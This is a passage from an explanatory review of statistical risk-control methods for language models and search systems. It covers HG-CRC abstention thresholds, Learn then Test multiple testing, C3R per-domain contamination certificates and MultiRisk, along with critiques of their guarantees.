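Most of HG-CRC's protection came from answering fewer questions. For each trial, Salem and colleagues chose a single threshold at which the model answered as many questions as it did under HG-CRC. The worst difficulty level then exceeded the limit about as often under both methods, in 1% to 2.4% of trials with an unchanged mix. With the usual global threshold, at which the model answers many more questions, the worst level exceeded the limit in 70% to 96% of trials. HG-CRC does automatically find a safe number of questions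 to answer, whereas the matched threshold could only be set using HG-CRC's results.

Separate thresholds help only when the groups' shares change. A change in the questions or the prompt can still invalidate them. When Salem and colleagues prompted Qwen to reason step by step but kept the old global threshold, its error rate rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

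### What the guarantee covers

Salem and colleagues ran two versions of HG-CRC, but the guarantee is exact only for the one that gives each level of the tree its own part of the calibration set. The experiments above use the other version, which calibrates every level on all the data. The questions that determine a lower threshold then also determine which questions are left for the node above, so calibration questions and new questions are no longer treated alike. Salem and colleagues also prove an exact guarantee for a third version, which they didn't run. It uses all the data but recalculates the lower thresholds with each new question included.

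They prove a weaker guarantee for the version used in the experiments. The chance that at least one node exceeds the limit is at most 5% plus the number of nodes times a slack term. The slack is the probability that adding one more calibration question would change the model's decision on a new question. They estimate it at under 0.5% on average, which would make the total about 7.5% for five nodes. In the worst case, on ARC, the slack was 34%, which makes the guarantee uninformative.

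On ARC, the share of questions answered was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points lower when the data were split, depending on the model. In simulations with a deeper tree and less informative scores, the loss reached about 14 points. For a developer who wants to publish a guarantee, losing a few more points seems minor compared with the 22 to 37 already lost.

All three versions limit the error rate of each node's answers, not the error rate of each group. Suppose a small group of hard questions has no certified node of its own, so the root decides which of them to answer. The root answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, which is within the limit. If 20 of the questions and 8 of the errors come from the hard group, the group's error rate is 40%. It would be 50% if all 10 errors came from that group. A developer who needs a guarantee for every group would have to drop the fallback and decline all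 questions from uncertified groups.

The trials are also weaker evidence than they look, both for and against the guarantee. Violations in 9% to 11% of trials with a global threshold seem to contradict the 5% error probability. Salem and colleagues attribute them to the bound being loose with only about 586 calibration questions, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. Counting a violation whenever the error rate on the test half exceeds 10% could explain the result. Suppose a fixed threshold makes the model answer 996 of the 1,172 questions and get 88 wrong, an error rate of 8.8%. With 498 answers in each half, the threshold passes if the calibration half has at most 38 errors, and the test half then has at least 50, which is just over 10%. This happens in about 11% of random splits, although the error rate over all 996 answers is within the limit.

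Salem and colleagues found no violations in 500 trials and conclude from the rule of three that the true violation rate could be up to 0.6%. But every trial reshuffles the same 1,172 questions, so this bound applies to other splits of those questions, not to new questions.

### Choosing among a hundred thresholds

HG-CRC tests 100 thresholds at each node and uses the loosest one that passes, but it divides the error probability only by the number of nodes. Its proof treats the chosen threshold as the only one tested. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) similarly uses the largest threshold that passes, and *IntroConformal* (2026) uses the least strict passing threshold out of up to 20,000, with only 400 calibration prompts.

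For example, suppose the scores carry no information, and the model's error rate is slightly above 10% at every threshold. Five thresholds let it answer 29, 46, 61, 76 and 89 calibration questions. They pass at the 5% level if the model makes at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 errors respectively, so each has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the chance that at least one passes is about 11.5%, and more thresholds would raise it further. The problem is smaller when the scores are informative, because thresholds far beyond the safe range will rarely pass.

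*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a multiple testing problem. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, with an exact binomial p-value if each answer is scored as right or wrong. A procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at 5% then selects the thresholds for which this hypothesis is rejected. With at least 95% probability, all the selected thresholds keep the error rate within the limit, so the developer can pick any of them, even after looking at the same data again.

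With the Bonferroni correction, testing 100 thresholds at one node takes 73 correct answers without an error, compared with 29 for a single threshold. With five nodes, testing 100 thresholds at each takes 88, compared with 44 for one threshold at each. Testing 20,000 thresholds at one node would take only 123.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *fixed sequence testing*, which needs no correction. The tester orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strict to loose, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure, as in drug trials with ranked endpoints. With this method, HG-CRC would stop at the first threshold that fails instead of searching for the loosest one that passes.

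Testing should start at a threshold where the model answers enough questions to pass. With 100 thresholds and 586 questions, the model answers only about six at the strictest threshold. That is too few to pass even without an error, so the procedure would stop there. In an image classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds at which the model answered for fewer than 25 images. A tester who doesn't know where the safe thresholds are can also start at several points and divide the error probability among them. In the experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, fixed sequence testing found much better thresholds than Bonferroni.

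A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, instead of the error rate among answers. Loosening the threshold never lowers this share, so the loosest threshold that passes is also the last one before the first failure. The error rate among answers can rise or fall, because a looser threshold also adds correct answers. But limiting the share of all questions gives a weaker guarantee. If a model answers 47.8% of questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, 21% of its answers are wrong.

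*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which balances competing objectives in language models, relies on a loss that never increases with the threshold. But *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that its risk both rose and fell as the threshold increased for many models and datasets, so it used Learn then Test.

### One certificate per domain in a search system

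HG-CRC assumes that the developer knows which group a question belongs to. *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (Manoharan, 2026) drops that assumption for search systems that cover several collections of documents. It measures failure by degree, as the share of the top ten results that come from the wrong collection, called contamination. In a test with four collections, contamination was 1.4% for finance, 0.6% for COVID-19 research, 63.0% for scientific claims and 55.9% for nutrition, and averaged 28.7% over all queries.

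Manoharan's method, C3R, removes results that seem to belong to another domain, using a separate threshold for each domain. Because users don't label their queries, a classifier guesses the domain, and the certificate has to allow for its mistakes. Let ρ be an upper bound on the share of a domain's queries that the classifier assigns elsewhere, and π an upper bound on the share of queries assigned to the domain that don't belong there. If the queries assigned to the domain have an average contamination of at most a, the domain's true contamination is at most

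(1 − ρ) · a/(1 − π) + ρ

The last term covers the worst case, in which every query assigned elsewhere gets only wrong results. For nutrition, ρ is 11% and π is 15%, so a certificate of 15% requires a ≈ 4%. For scientific claims, ρ alone is 23%, so no threshold can meet the 5% limit that Manoharan set, and the system returns nothing for that domain.

With limits of 5% for scientific claims and 15% for the rest, C3R certified finance in all 1,000 random splits of the data and nutrition in 34% of them. It never certified scientific claims or COVID-19 research, which had only 50 queries. It never exceeded a limit it had certified. A single threshold based on the average exceeded the limit for scientific claims in every split and the limit for nutrition in 53%. Unlike Salem and colleagues, Manoharan warns that repeated splits of the same data show only that the procedure is stable, and bases the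 claim about new queries on the proof and a simulation.

C3R also accounts for the choice of threshold. Removing more results can raise a query's contamination, so Manoharan replaces the contamination at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. These values can only rise as the threshold loosens, so C3R needs no correction for the number of thresholds. The replacement added at most 2.4 percentage points to the contamination at the thresholds used.

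The certificates for four domains require 13 statements: two about the classifier for each domain, one about the contamination of each assigned group, and one about queries that the classifier can't place. Manoharan uses a Bonferroni correction to divide a total error probability of 10% among them, because they may depend on each other. The average certificate for nutrition was 70.9%, and the Šidák correction would have lowered it to 69.3%. These averages count a domain without a certificate as 100%. Since a successful certificate is about 15%, Šidák would have certified nutrition in about 36% of the divisions instead of 34%. The choice of correction therefore hardly matters, and a better classifier would help much more.

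For scientific claims, C3R could certify a looser limit of 40%, but the top ten results then contained only 12% of the relevant documents. At the same limit, the best competing filter that Manoharan calibrated the same way kept 2% of them.

### Several harms at once

A developer may want one model to meet several limits at the same time, for example on dangerous advice, privacy and false claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method covers this too. For each setting of the thresholds, the tester computes a p-value for every harm and keeps the largest. The setting passes only if that p-value is small enough. Because every harm must pass, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of harms, but still needs to correct for the number of settings.

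In one experiment, an image classifier had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar and leave the true label out of its answer for at most 1% of the rest. The procedure searched about a million pairs of thresholds, and each successful test passed its share of the allowed error probability to neighbouring pairs. The procedure was allowed a 10% chance of breaking a limit and broke one in about 10% of trials, so it was hardly more cautious than it had to be.

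*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the correction for many settings by applying the filters in a fixed order. A response that exceeds the first threshold triggers the first action, such as declining to answer. Otherwise the system checks the second threshold, and so on. The algorithm sets the thresholds one after another, each as strict as its limit allows. In a test on a language model with two safety filters and one uncertainty filter, it met all three limits at a lower cost than Learn then Test.

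Part of that advantage comes from a weaker guarantee. *MultiRisk* keeps each risk within its limit on average over many calibration sets, while Learn then Test does so with a chosen probability for the calibration set actually used. An average limit of 10% would allow a risk of 5% after half of all calibrations and 15% after the other half. The limits in *MultiRisk* also apply to the penalty assigned to each filter's action. In Joshi and colleagues' example of a filter that declines unsafe requests, the limit is on how often the model declines, not how many unsafe answers get through.

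A guarantee that holds on average makes it easier to cover many harms, because it has no error probability to divide among them. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) extends such a guarantee to any number of losses, even infinitely many, that depend on one shared decision, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number grows. The shared threshold must still satisfy the strictest limit, so adding a harm can reduce the share of questions the model answers even without a statistical correction.
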